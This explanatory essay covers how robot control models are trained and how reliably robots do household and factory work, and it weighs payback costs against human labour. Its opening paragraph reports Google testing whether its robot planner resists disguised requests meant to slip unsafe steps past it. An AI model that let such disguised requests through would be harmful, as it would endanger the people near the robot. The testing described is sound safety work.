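The planner is a convenient place for safety checks because each step passes through it before the robot moves. Google tests whether its planner refuses unsafe steps and asks a person when it is unsure, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Someone might still get an unsafe step past the planner by disguising the request. Google published a test of this in November 2026, and two reports give different results for its newer planning model, Gemini 4 Argon. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.5%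 of disguised requests, up from 82% for ER 2, while UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%. The two outlets may be describing different parts of the test. The figures are Google's own, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

### Generating the movements

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It learns from examples of robots or people handling things like the stuck cap, so nobody has to write rules for it. Google's planner often uses such a model as one of its tools.

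Engineers call the rule that connects what a robot senses to what it does a *policy*, and usually write it as π. Here the policy is a probability distribution over the robot's next H movements:

π(A | images, q, instruction), where A = (a₁, a₂, …, a_H)

The list q contains the current position of every joint, and each a contains the target positions for one moment. A robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, needs 14 numbers per moment. If it makes 50 movements a second and H is 50, A covers one second and contains 700 numbers. Engineers call this block of movements an *action chunk*.

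The policy has to be a distribution because a task often has several good solutions. Suppose half the people in the training examples opened the flap by its left edge and half by its right. A network that output the average would push the middle, which doesn't open the flap. A distribution can give each edge a 50% chance, and the robot then picks one.

Developers usually start with a model that has learned from text and images on the internet, so it can recognise a filter cap before it has controlled any robot. They then train it on robot movements. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, built its model π0.7 this way. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 combines a version of Google's Gemma 3 that has four billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) with an "action expert", a smaller network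 with 860 million parameters that generates the movements.

### Movements as words

One way to get movements out of a language model is to treat them as a kind of text. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A developer can divide each joint's range into, say, 256 intervals and give each interval its own token. The model then predicts movements as it predicts text, one token after another:

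P(A | scene) = P(token 1 | scene) × P(token 2 | scene, token 1) × …

Developers can reuse their training methods for language, and the model can represent both the left-edge and the right-edge solution. But rounding makes the robot's movements less precise. If a joint turns through 180 degrees, each of the 256 intervals is 0.7 degrees wide, which is nearly a centimetre at the end of a 70-centimetre arm. Finer intervals, or tokens that represent small changes in position, reduce this error.

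Speed is harder to fix. The model has to run once for every token, so the one-second chunk above takes 700 runs. If each run took a hundredth of a second, the robot would need seven seconds to prepare one second of movement. *From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on Physical Intelligence's models, describes a more compact code called FAST. It stores the overall shape of each joint's path instead of every position along it, much as a compressed photograph stores smooth areas in little data. If FAST cut the chunk to 50 tokens, the robot would need half a second to prepare it.

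### Movements from noise

*Flow matching* generates the whole chunk at once, with no rounding. It starts with random numbers and changes them, in a few steps, into a usable set of movements. To train the network, developers take a recorded chunk A and an equally long list of random numbers ε, and blend them:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The number τ sets the blend. At τ = 0 it is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. As τ rises from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from ε to A, and its direction of travel is always A − ε. The network v receives the blend, the value of τ and the scene, and has to predict that direction. Its loss, the number that training reduces, is

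L = E ‖v(A^τ, τ, scene) − (A − ε)‖²

The loss is the squared difference between the predicted direction and the correct one, averaged over many recordings, random lists and values of τ. For a single joint, suppose the recorded position is 10 degrees, the random number is 2 and τ is 0.25. The blend is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, and the correct direction is 10 − 2 = 8. If the network predicts 6, the squared error is (6 − 8)² = 4.

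When the robot is working, there is no recording to aim for. The program draws a new random list, uses the network to predict a direction and moves the list a small way in that direction. It then repeats the prediction and the move. With ten steps, each one adds a tenth of the predicted direction. In the example, if the network were perfect, each step would add 0.8, taking the joint from 2 to 10.

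The robot pushes one edge of the flap rather than the middle, even though squared error usually teaches a network to predict an average. At the start, when the list is mostly noise, the predicted direction is close to an average of the two solutions. But each step brings the list a little nearer to one of them, and the network then predicts a direction towards that one. Different random starts therefore lead the robot to push different edges.

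The ten steps take ten runs of the network, however many movements the chunk contains, and the network can be much smaller than the language model. But language models don't learn by flow matching. An untrained action expert makes large errors at first, and correcting them can damage what the larger model learned from the internet. The tutorial describes a method called Knowledge Insulation, which protects the larger model from this. In its published form, the larger model learns movements as tokens while the action expert learns by flow matching.

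### A slow model and a fast controller

Large models contain more knowledge but run too slowly to keep up with a moving robot. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres in half a second. If a cup slips during that time, a robot that corrects its grip only twice a second will probably drop it.

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, dealt with this by running two networks at different speeds in Helix, a system it announced in February 2025. The larger network has seven billion parameters and runs seven to nine times a second. It interprets the images and the instruction and summarises them as a list of numbers. The smaller network, with 80 million parameters, takes the latest summary, along with new images and joint positions, and outputs movements 200 times a second. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels about six centimetres between updates from the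 large network and 2.5 millimetres between updates from the small one. The small network can therefore respond to a slipping cup before the large one finishes its next summary.

Action chunks also hide some of the delay, because the robot can carry out one chunk while the model prepares the next. But the robot is then following a plan based on old images. If it carried out a full second of movement before checking again, it might keep turning a cap that had already come loose. Developers can have the model replace a chunk before it ends, but this takes more computing power.

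The computer's location also affects how quickly a robot responds. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google released to its partners in November 2026, runs on cloud servers, so each command has to cross a network. For robots that can't work with this delay, Google has a smaller model that runs on the robot itself. Pairing two models hasn't fully solved the speed problem either. Hansen and Xu write that their planner avoids "stop-and-think" pauses. But XYZ's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów* reports that Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said robots of the same generation still move slowly because they have to stop and think about the next movement.

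### Where the training data comes from

Language models learned from trillions of words that people had written for other reasons. Repair forums contain thousands of descriptions of how to unscrew a filter cap, but almost no record of how hard anyone turned it or how they adjusted their grip when the cap slipped. Robot developers have to collect most of that information themselves.

The most direct way to collect training data is *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot at a distance while a computer records the images and movements. Because the recordings come from the robot's own body, the model can copy the movements directly. But each hour of data takes a person and a robot at least an hour to record. Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of this data. For π0.5, a 2025 model meant to work in unfamiliar homes, Physical Intelligence used about 400 hours from mobile robots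 doing household tasks. These made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training, and the rest came from other robots and from the internet. Once a model has learned from many robots, adapting it to a new one can be fairly quick. Parada writes that Google's on-device model typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot.

Teleoperation also has limits. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, quotes a list of them from Benjie Holson, a roboticist he works with. The operator usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and can't feel what they touch. Holson guesses from videos that precision is one to three centimetres as a result, which is enough for folding towels but not for screwing a cap on straight.

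Video of people at work is much cheaper. Brooks cites reports that Tesla was moving from teleoperation to filming workers who wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras, and that Figure planned to teach its robots from first-person video. *HuGe* (2026) describes training humanoid robots with first-person experience. But a developer has to convert the motion of a human hand into the motion of a robot's hand, which may have different joints or only two fingers. Cameras also don't record force, so a hand turning a stuck cap gently may look the same as one turning it with all its strength until the cap moves.

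The largest collection published in 2025 came from Generalist, another robotics start-up, and combined different methods and sites. The company said in November that it had trained its model GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. A person awake for 16 hours a day would take 46 years to live through 270,000 hours. Children learn to use their hands in far less time, so either the model learns much less from each hour or the recordings lack something that children get from handling things. Rao remarked that robots learn much less efficiently than people, who can adjust after a single mistake, which fits the first explanation. Brooks favours the second.

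Simulation can produce data faster than real time. For its humanoid model GR00T N1 (2025), NVIDIA generated 780,000 simulated examples in 11 hours, the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations. The forces in a simulator are known exactly, but they may differ from real ones because friction, soft materials and small contacts are hard to calculate. A robot can therefore learn a grip that works only in the simulator, so developers usually combine simulated and real examples. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes how Google used Gemini 4 Argon to turn camera recordings of a real scene into thousands of simulated trials, then trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 on both these and real demonstrations.

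Robots can also practise by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. This gives them experience of mistakes and recoveries, which expert demonstrations lack. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence improved its π*0.6 model using its robots' own attempts and corrections from people. In March 2026, the company reported a faster method that improves precise movements with a few hours of data. Reinforcement learning works poorly from scratch, so developers tend to use it last, after demonstrations have taught the model to succeed some of the time.

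All this would be easier if a model could combine skills it had learned separately. With 20 kinds of movement and 50 kinds of object, there are 1,000 combinations to demonstrate, but a model that learned the movements and objects separately might need examples of only 70 things. Physical Intelligence claims the "first signs" of this ability in *π0.7* (2026), such as using unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The company also had a new robot fold laundry without any examples of that robot doing so, though there were some from other robots.

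The evidence from Google is less encouraging. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google had specifically trained the model for every task in its launch video. Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, told reporters that developers still have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and a broad range of tasks. Physical Intelligence, by contrast, says that π0.7 performs as well as models adjusted for single tasks. The two statements don't directly conflict, because the companies used different robots and tasks.

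### Whether dexterity depends on touch

Researchers disagree about whether better AI would solve most of these problems or robots also need a kind of information that their makers don't collect. Binder, who has written a series on how fast an economy could grow with automated labour, takes the first view, arguing that an AI able to do all remote work could also learn to operate robots. People already fly drones, drive cranes and perform surgery remotely, and they usually become passable at controlling a new machine within hours and proficient within months. An AI that could do every remote job would need the same skills, including real-time control, spatial reasoning and the ability to learn from experience.

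Brooks, who has built robots for decades and whose company makes wheeled robots for warehouses, thinks today's humanoids will not learn dexterity from the data their makers collect. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long.

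Brooks also argues that networks learned speech, vision and language after engineers had put the data into a suitable form, although developers like to say the networks learned from raw data. Engineers split sound into frequency bands, kept neighbouring pixels together and divided text into tokens. Much of this relied on technology that people had built to send speech, pictures and writing to one another. Nobody has equivalent technology for recording, sending and replaying touch. Brooks therefore expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

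The match experiment partly supports Binder too, because the woman did light the match. He points out that people with numb fingertips can still hold a full glass, and that people with simple hook prostheses farm and weld. But these people have a lifetime of experience, and they still have some feeling. The woman could sense forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and the cable that closes a hook passes some of the force back to the wearer's shoulder. These cases show that a person can manage with much less touch than usual, but not that a robot could learn the work from video alone.

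Later events have weakened one of Brooks's examples. In September 2025 he cited 15 household tasks that Holson had proposed as a challenge for humanoids, such as cleaning peanut butter off a robot's own hand. Within months, Physical Intelligence showed robots doing most of them with cameras and simple grippers. But it had to train its model further for the tasks, and a single demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. Holson has since proposed a harder list, which nobody has completed.

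The gap in the data may also be temporary. Brooks himself describes an MIT device that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove, so the sensors record what happens as the person handles things. According to Infobae, Gemini Robotics 2.5 learned partly from 5,000 hours of touch data collected in China. Neither UA.News nor Infobae's other article on the release mentions this, so the claim needs confirmation. If true, one of the leading developers has begun to collect the kind of data that Brooks said was missing.

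Binder and Brooks disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Brooks is writing about humanoids that take over existing jobs unchanged, while Binder includes any machine and allows factories to change the work to suit it. For example, an automatic screwdriver can detect a crooked thread from how the resistance rises, without anything like a fingertip. Binder also accepts that robots may struggle for a long time with routing loose cables and with work that people do by feel, such as reaching connectors they can't see. He guesses that a few percent of the tasks in an industrial economy couldn't be automated today, even with AGI.

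His claim about remote work is true almost by definition if that work includes operating robots from a distance, since an AI would have to do that to qualify. If it means only office work, current models give some reason to doubt the claim. Fable 5 writes excellent software but mapped a wall as a doorway, and Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog in minutes but couldn't push a ball back to its starting point. So an AI could take over most desk jobs well before it can operate a robot in someone's kitchen.

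Teleoperation can distinguish between the two explanations for a particular job. Suppose an experienced repairer controls a robot remotely and tries to remove a stuck filter. If they succeed, the robot's body and sensors are good enough, and a better model could in principle do the same. If they fail after plenty of practice, a more intelligent model with the same cameras and grippers would probably fail too, and the robot needs better hands or a sense of touch.

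## How reliably robots work outside demonstrations

A robot that removes a washing machine filter on camera has hands, sensors and a control model that can do the job at least once. The machine's owner also needs to know how often the robot would succeed in their home, and who would clean up the water when it failed.

### What a demonstration video leaves out

Figure, the humanoid maker behind the Helix models, published a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes 61 consecutive actions over four minutes without human help, but notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts. Without those figures, the video doesn't show how reliably the robot works. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all 61 on 54% of attempts, and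 Figure would need about two takes on average. At 95% per action, it would complete them on only 4% of attempts, and Figure would need about 23.

A familiar room also makes the work easier. The model in the dishwasher video, Helix 02, depended on data from the places where the robot would later operate, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). In a Physical Intelligence video, a robot unlocking a door turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, take this as a sign that the robot had trained on that particular lock. They advise readers not to assume that a robot can handle new objects or places unless its maker has shown it doing so.

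Some of the bedroom-tidying videos that Rivière and Denain reviewed run at up to ten times normal speed. In other videos, a person may be controlling the robot off camera. The robotics company 1X has shown its home robot, NEO, watering plants, but Rivière and Denain doubt that it was working autonomously.

### Four ways to measure reliability

A robot's *success rate* is the share of attempts in which it completes the whole task without help. Its *cycle time* is how long it takes to do the task once and be ready to start again. Its *mean time between failures* is its total working time divided by the number of failures. Its *intervention rate* is how often a person has to step in, usually counted per hour or per hundred tasks.

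If the success rate is p and the cycle time is T, then

mean time between failed attempts = T/(1 − p)

A robot that attempts a task once a minute and succeeds 99% of the time fails about once every 100 minutes. Manufacturers often count only mechanical breakdowns as failures, which can make the time between failures look much longer.

Robots don't always need human help when an attempt fails. Rivière and Denain describe a DYNA Robotics robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate. Nobody had to intervene, although about five napkins must have been folded badly.

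The success rate also depends on whether unfinished work earns credit. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge competition, robots attempt 100 household activities in simulation. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes one entry, a robot's score is the fraction of goals it meets. If each toy counted as one goal, a robot that put away 13 of 14 toys would score 0.93, but it would score zero if unfinished work earned no credit.

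### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

On September 17, 2026, Figure's head, Brett Adcock, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its robots in places they had never seen. Adcock (2026) also posted four hours of video. The robots ran a new model, Helix 2.5, and their chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed.

Figure collected no data in those homes, and it kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the data it used to teach the chores. But the robots had learned all three chores in other places, and Figure used a separately adjusted version of the model for each chore. The test therefore measured whether a robot can do a chore it has already learned when it is in a new home, not whether it can work out a new chore.

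The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or pull two pillows and both top corners of a duvet to the head of the bed and smooth the duvet. It had up to a minute per toy and three minutes per towel. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, unfinished chores earned no credit, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure.

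The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. Figure also tested an otherwise identical model without first training it on Index, its large collection of recordings of human behaviour. That model completed 35 attempts, or 8%, although Figure reports 9% in its text. The counts for each chore in the table come from Figure's charts, as copied in a Korean summary, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026). The last column is an estimate of how often the robot handled each item correctly, assuming its success on each item was independent of the others.

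| Chore | Items to get right | Completed without Index | Completed with Index | Estimated success per item with Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | about 14 | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 94% |
| Folding towels | 4 | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 89% |
| Making a bed | 4 | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 91% |

The robot completed the toy chore least often because that chore gave it more chances to fail. It probably handled individual toys more reliably than individual towels. For the same reason, the gain from Index looks larger when Figure counts whole chores. A model that succeeds with 81% of toys will clear about 5% of rooms, and raising its success rate per toy to 94% will let it clear eight times as many.

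### From 56% to 99%

If a chore has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of completing the chore is

P = sⁿ, so s = P^(1/n)

If a chore takes ten steps, a 56% success rate implies that each step succeeds about 94.4% of the time (0.56^(1/10)). To complete 99% of chores, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.9% of steps, cutting its failures from about 56 per thousand steps to one per thousand.

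The steps in a real task aren't independent, partly because a robot can correct some of its mistakes. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a Helix 2.5 video in which the robot missed the last object on its first try, then picked it up from another angle. The 56% already includes recoveries like this, so the remaining failures are ones the robot didn't notice or couldn't fix in time. These may be harder to eliminate.

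Failures may also be concentrated in certain homes, such as those with narrow bedrooms or slippery folding surfaces. One family might then see a success rate well above 56% and another well below it. Figure's test averaged fewer than five attempts per chore in each home, which is too few to reliably estimate the success rate in any single home.

A household that gave the robot three chores a day would have to finish or redo about nine a week at a 56% success rate, and about one every five weeks at 99%. Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability could open a large consumer market. At 90%, the same household would still have about two failures a week, which might be acceptable if the robot folded towels badly but not if it flooded the house.

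Speed matters less in a home than in a factory. In Figure's video, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, which is no problem if the owner is at work. But owners won't leave a robot alone unless they trust it not to break something, so its slowness stops mattering only once it is reliable.

Figure designed and ran the test itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has peer-reviewed the results. Figure says it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

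### Independent tests

*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a test that other laboratories can repeat cheaply. The researchers put robot arms in boxes with controlled lighting and ran seven models for more than 800 attempts of 90 seconds each, including setup and test runs. The tasks included putting bread on a plate, stacking a block, folding a towel and opening a toy-sized oven.

One of the models, ACT, did poorly even on short tasks at a table, succeeding in 18% of attempts on versions similar to its training examples and 8% on less familiar versions. It folded the towel in two of five familiar cases and none of the unfamiliar ones. ACT is an older method that copies demonstrations without first learning from a broad collection of behaviour, so its closest counterpart in Figure's test is the model without Index. The robots and tasks are too different for a direct comparison with Helix 2.5.

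The benchmark also shows why a few attempts can mislead. The researchers tried each version of each task only once per model. In the task of putting a bowl on a coaster, ACT failed all five familiar versions but succeeded at one of the five unfamiliar ones, presumably by luck. With five attempts, one success changes the score by 20 percentage points.

Rivière and Denain found that, as of February 2026, laundry folding and bedroom tidying were the household tasks closest to practical use. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success folding T-shirts and shorts, but 75% on harder items such as jeans. No robot had cleaned a whole kitchen after a meal. Several could do parts of the job, such as loading large dishes into a dishwasher or wiping a counter, but companies had not tested them with a nearly full dishwasher or dried-on food. Cooking was further behind, because a robot can't undo mistakes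 such as dropping an egg or burning the onions.

Moving around has proved easier than handling things. A robot can cross a room even if its position is off by ten centimetres, but the same error will make it miss a glass it is reaching for. Delivery robots, underwater inspection vehicles and robotaxis therefore already do commercial work, though the safety records of robotaxis are a separate subject.

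### Loading parts in a Chinese factory

Factories can remove much of the variation that makes homes difficult for robots by putting parts in the same place every time, keeping the lighting steady and giving each robot one job. At ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel hub bearings, 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics each have their own workstation. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they load and unload more than ten types of part with a success rate above 98%.

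At first, the robots' hands couldn't hold the parts steadily, and the companies needed about 15,000 practice grasps to adjust the grip force and control software. Success rates above 95% had been achievable in the laboratory, but the factory floor added oil stains, changing light and people walking past. The companies had to keep collecting data on the production line to get the rate above 98% there.

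A Kuavo humanoid takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker. A conventional robot arm can complete a cycle in as little as ten seconds, but it can't adapt directly to new tooling, and small manufacturers often change what their lines produce. City News Service reports that manual loading is still normal at such firms, so the humanoids are competing mainly with people.

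At 37.5 seconds per cycle, the middle of that range, a robot completes 96 cycles an hour. If 2% fail, that is about two failures an hour, or one every 31 minutes. Fifteen robots would have about 29 failures an hour. If a person had to fix each one and took two minutes, the work would keep one person busy nearly all the time. The real workload is probably lower, since the reported success rate is above 98% and the robots may correct some failures themselves.

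A robot with this cycle time would need a success rate of about 99.87% to average one failure per eight-hour shift. City News Service reports that the robots' mean time between failures already meets the required standard. That measure probably covers mechanical breakdowns rather than loading failures, because a loading failure every half hour would be poor for a factory machine.

Long hours can make up for the slow pace. A person who takes 15 seconds per part can load 1,920 parts in eight hours without a break, and a robot that takes 37.5 seconds needs 20 hours to match that. But the ZhaoFeng robots seem to have worked far less than 20 hours a day. In a year, they ran for about 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts. At 37.5 seconds each, 60,000 parts take 625 hours, so the 1,000 hours is probably the total for all the robots. That would be only about 67 hours per robot if all 15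 were there from the start. The robots did useful work, but their running time is closer to that of a long trial than a year of full shifts.

City News Service does not expect humanoids to take on more technical work in car production, such as assembling wiring, welding or painting, for at least eight years. Conventional robots already weld and paint cars in many factories, so this limit is specific to humanoids.

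### BMW, Toyota and the warehouses

Figure's robot, the Figure 02, also spent ten months in 2025 at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, picking up sheet-metal parts and positioning them for welding. According to BMW data cited in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, it handled more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation, for over 30,000 cars. That is about one part every 50 seconds.

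These totals show that the robots could keep doing one job for months, but not how often a robot dropped a part or a worker had to help. A run of 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours could include ten interventions or a thousand. BMW also had to add safety barriers and partitions to the factory and improve its 5G coverage.

Toyota's Canadian operation uses Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, in an area away from people. Digit therefore doesn't have to predict what a nearby worker will do, which is one of the hardest parts of the job. If it gets stuck, it can stop and wait with little danger to anyone. Good results in these conditions are weak evidence that it could work beside a person, let alone in a home with small children.

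The most reliable handling robots in Rivière and Denain's review work in warehouses and look nothing like people. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that moves items in and out of storage pods. It works in an area without people and calls for a human when it meets something it can't handle. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. A robot that succeeded 99.9% of the time would fail about once every ten hours if it had the same 37.5-second cycle as a Kuavo.

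### When a person takes over remotely

A company can sell a robot before its AI is reliable if people can take control when the robot gets stuck. 1X plans to do this with NEO, its home robot. According to Market Business News, NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and its owner can schedule a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated jobs. 1X's order page said that US deliveries would start in 2026, but that is not evidence of how well NEO works in people's homes.

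Loki Robotics, which makes wheeled cleaning robots, said by early 2026 that its robots had been working eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months. But it also said that many unusual situations had required a person to operate the robots remotely.

A clean kitchen may be equally useful to its owner whether an AI or a person moved the robot's arms, but the two cases are very different evidence about what AI can do. Suppose a robot completes 70 of 100 chores alone and remote operators complete another 28. The company can truthfully advertise that customers get 98% of their chores done, although the AI's success rate is 70%. Figure's 56% is a stricter measure because runs that needed a person to step in for safety counted as failures.

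"Remote help" can also mean very different amounts of work. An operator might spend five seconds confirming which cupboard the plates belong in and leave the rest to the AI, or steer both arms for 20 minutes. A company could make its claims clearer by publishing the share of chores its robot completed without remote help and the minutes of operator time per hour of robot work. If a robot needs six minutes of help an hour, one operator could in theory look after ten robots, though probably fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. If it needs help for the full hour, the company still needs one operator for every robot.

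When a robot is fully teleoperated, a person makes the decisions and the machine carries them out, so the AI isn't really acting. This is the reverse of Andon Labs' shops, where an AI manager makes the plans and people carry them out. The owner of a teleoperated robot also has to accept that a stranger may see inside their home, so they need to know when an operator can connect and what the robot records.

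Teleoperation may still be a good way to reach autonomy. Each time an operator frees a stuck cap, the company gets paid for the chore and records how to do something its model couldn't. If the recordings help, operators should spend fewer minutes helping per hour of robot work. A rising number of completed chores would not show that the recordings help, because the company could also complete more chores by hiring more operators.

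### Holson's Humanoid Olympic Games

In September 2025, Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for robots called the "Humanoid Olympic Games". The tasks ranged from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. At the time, Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. He warned that laundry folding, which had become popular in robot videos, happened to suit existing methods, and that robots would need new methods to become generally useful.

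In a follow-up post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson wrote that robots had completed nearly all the tasks within three months, which was 15 months sooner than he had expected. The four remaining tasks were entering through a self-closing door with a lever handle, hanging up a dress shirt, peeling an orange without a tool, and completing the strictest version of the key task, in which the robot has to position the key and unlock the door with one hand.

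The fast progress surprised a specialist, so it is good evidence that general methods can learn difficult movements. But an entrant needs only one successful video. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded at the Olympic tasks about 52% of the time on average. The company had collected less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks, so more data might raise that figure. Its demonstrations also didn't test whether the robots could use a different key or open a different door.

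Holson's harder set has 15 tasks, including catching a thrown egg, separating a yolk using the shell, hammering a nail flush with the wood, opening a granola bar, turning to page 67 of a paperback the robot is holding, and helping a person carry a coffee table through a door. Some readers had complained that robots in the earlier cleaning videos waved a sponge without cleaning much, so one new task is to wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

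Robots may take up to ten times as long as Holson did, so they have 46 minutes to put on a duvet cover. Entrants must send an uncut video, but Holson has stopped asking them to show it at normal speed, joking that it was impossible to get robot companies to do so.

Holson's harder set of tasks still appears to be unfinished, but Figure's Helix 2.5 comes close to one of the easier tasks in it, making a bed. Figure's robot had to arrange only two pillows and a duvet, while Holson also requires top and bottom sheets and decorative pillows. However, Figure reported results from 140 attempts at its easier version, whereas a robot could win Holson's medal by making the harder bed once.

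## When a robot is cheaper than a worker, and what happens to jobs

Even a robot that reliably loads parts or makes beds won't sell if a person does the same work for less. A cheap robot can cost more per task than a well-paid worker if it works slowly, stands idle for most of the week or needs constant watching.

### The cost of one completed task

A buyer pays for the robot and for its installation, which can include barriers, special grippers and weeks of engineers' time. Call the total K. If the robot works for L hours before it wears out, each hour uses up K/L of that money. Each hour also costs m for upkeep, such as repairs and electricity, and w/n for supervision, where w is an attendant's hourly wage and n is the number of robots the attendant looks after. In that hour, the robot makes r attempts and completes a share p of them. If each failed attempt costs f in spoiled goods, a completed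 task costs

c = (K/L + m + w/n + r(1 − p)f) / (rp)

A robot's cost per task is the cost of an hour of its work divided by the number of tasks it completes in that hour.

In an invented example, a worker paid $30 an hour loads 60 parts an hour, which comes to 50 cents a part. A robot costs $60,000 including installation and lasts 10,000 working hours, which comes to $6 an hour. Upkeep adds $1 an hour and a shared attendant adds $2. The robot makes 24 attempts an hour, succeeds at 98% of them and spoils $1 of material each time it fails. An hour of its work costs $9.48 and produces about 23.5 loaded parts, at about 40 cents each. The robot is cheaper than the worker as long as it lasts more than about 7,250 hours.

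The success rate in the formula has to count every task the company gave the robot. In a trial, Amazon's Vulcan arm succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts to take an item out of storage. But BTW Media reports that the system put off many requests without trying them, so the robot completed only 4,690 of the 6,561 it received, or 71.5%. Amazon still needed another way to pick the rest. A person who has to stand by for those three items in ten costs more than three-tenths of a wage, because the company also pays for the time spent waiting.

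### From six weeks to three years

Binder (2026) makes a much more favourable calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That price assumes that factories build humanoids in the same numbers as cars, but it is close to current prices. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. Binder describes a time when AI can do all the mental work people do, so his robot needs no attendant and works as fast as a person.

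The humanoids loading parts at ZhaoFeng work at about 40% of a skilled worker's speed. At that speed, Binder's robot would replace only $12 of labour an hour, and payback would take 2,500 hours. If installation cost as much as the robot, payback would take 5,000 hours. Adding one attendant, paid $30 an hour, for every 15 robots would reduce the saving by $2 an hour per robot and extend payback to 6,000 hours. These illustrative figures leave out upkeep and failures.

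| | Investment | Saving per hour | Hours to pay back | At 2,000 hours a year | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's example | $30,000 | $30 | 1,000 | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| At 40% of human speed | $30,000 | $12 | 2,500 | 15 months | 15 weeks |
| With installation as well | $60,000 | $12 | 5,000 | 2.5 years | 30 weeks |
| With a shared attendant as well | $60,000 | $10 | 6,000 | 3 years | 36 weeks |

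Of the three changes, speed matters most. If the robot in the last row worked as fast as a person, it would pay for itself in about 2,140 hours. Free installation would cut the payback time to 3,000 hours, and free supervision would cut it to 5,000. Halving the robot's price would still leave a payback time of 4,500 hours, because the installation cost would stay the same.

The number of hours a robot works each year has an even larger effect on how long it takes to pay for itself. Running the same robot around the clock instead of for one shift shortens the wait from three years to about eight months. This is a problem for home robots, which would work far fewer hours. Suppose a $20,000 robot does housework for an hour a day and lasts five years. At 40% of human speed, its 1,825 hours of work replace 730 hours of a person's, so the purchase price alone is about $27 per hour replaced. Many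 households could hire a cleaner for about that much.

Supervision is a small cost in the table only because 15 robots share one attendant. With five robots per attendant, payback takes 10,000 hours. With two, the attendant costs $15 an hour per robot, more than the $12 of labour each robot replaces, so the owner never recovers the investment. The same may be true of a robot that often needs a remote operator, however cheap it is to build.

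A robot's working life can also end before the robot wears out, if the factory stops making the product. The Economist's *Manufacturing's ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026) reports that when iPhones lost their round home button, their manufacturer Foxconn reprogrammed the robots that had fitted it to install microchips. General-purpose AI could make such changes cheaper, which would lengthen L and reduce installation costs. General Motors had less success in the 1980s with a planned factory without workers in Saginaw, Michigan. Its robots couldn't tell car models apart, costs ran far over budget, and the company eventually closed the factory.

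### Low wages, leases and empty posts

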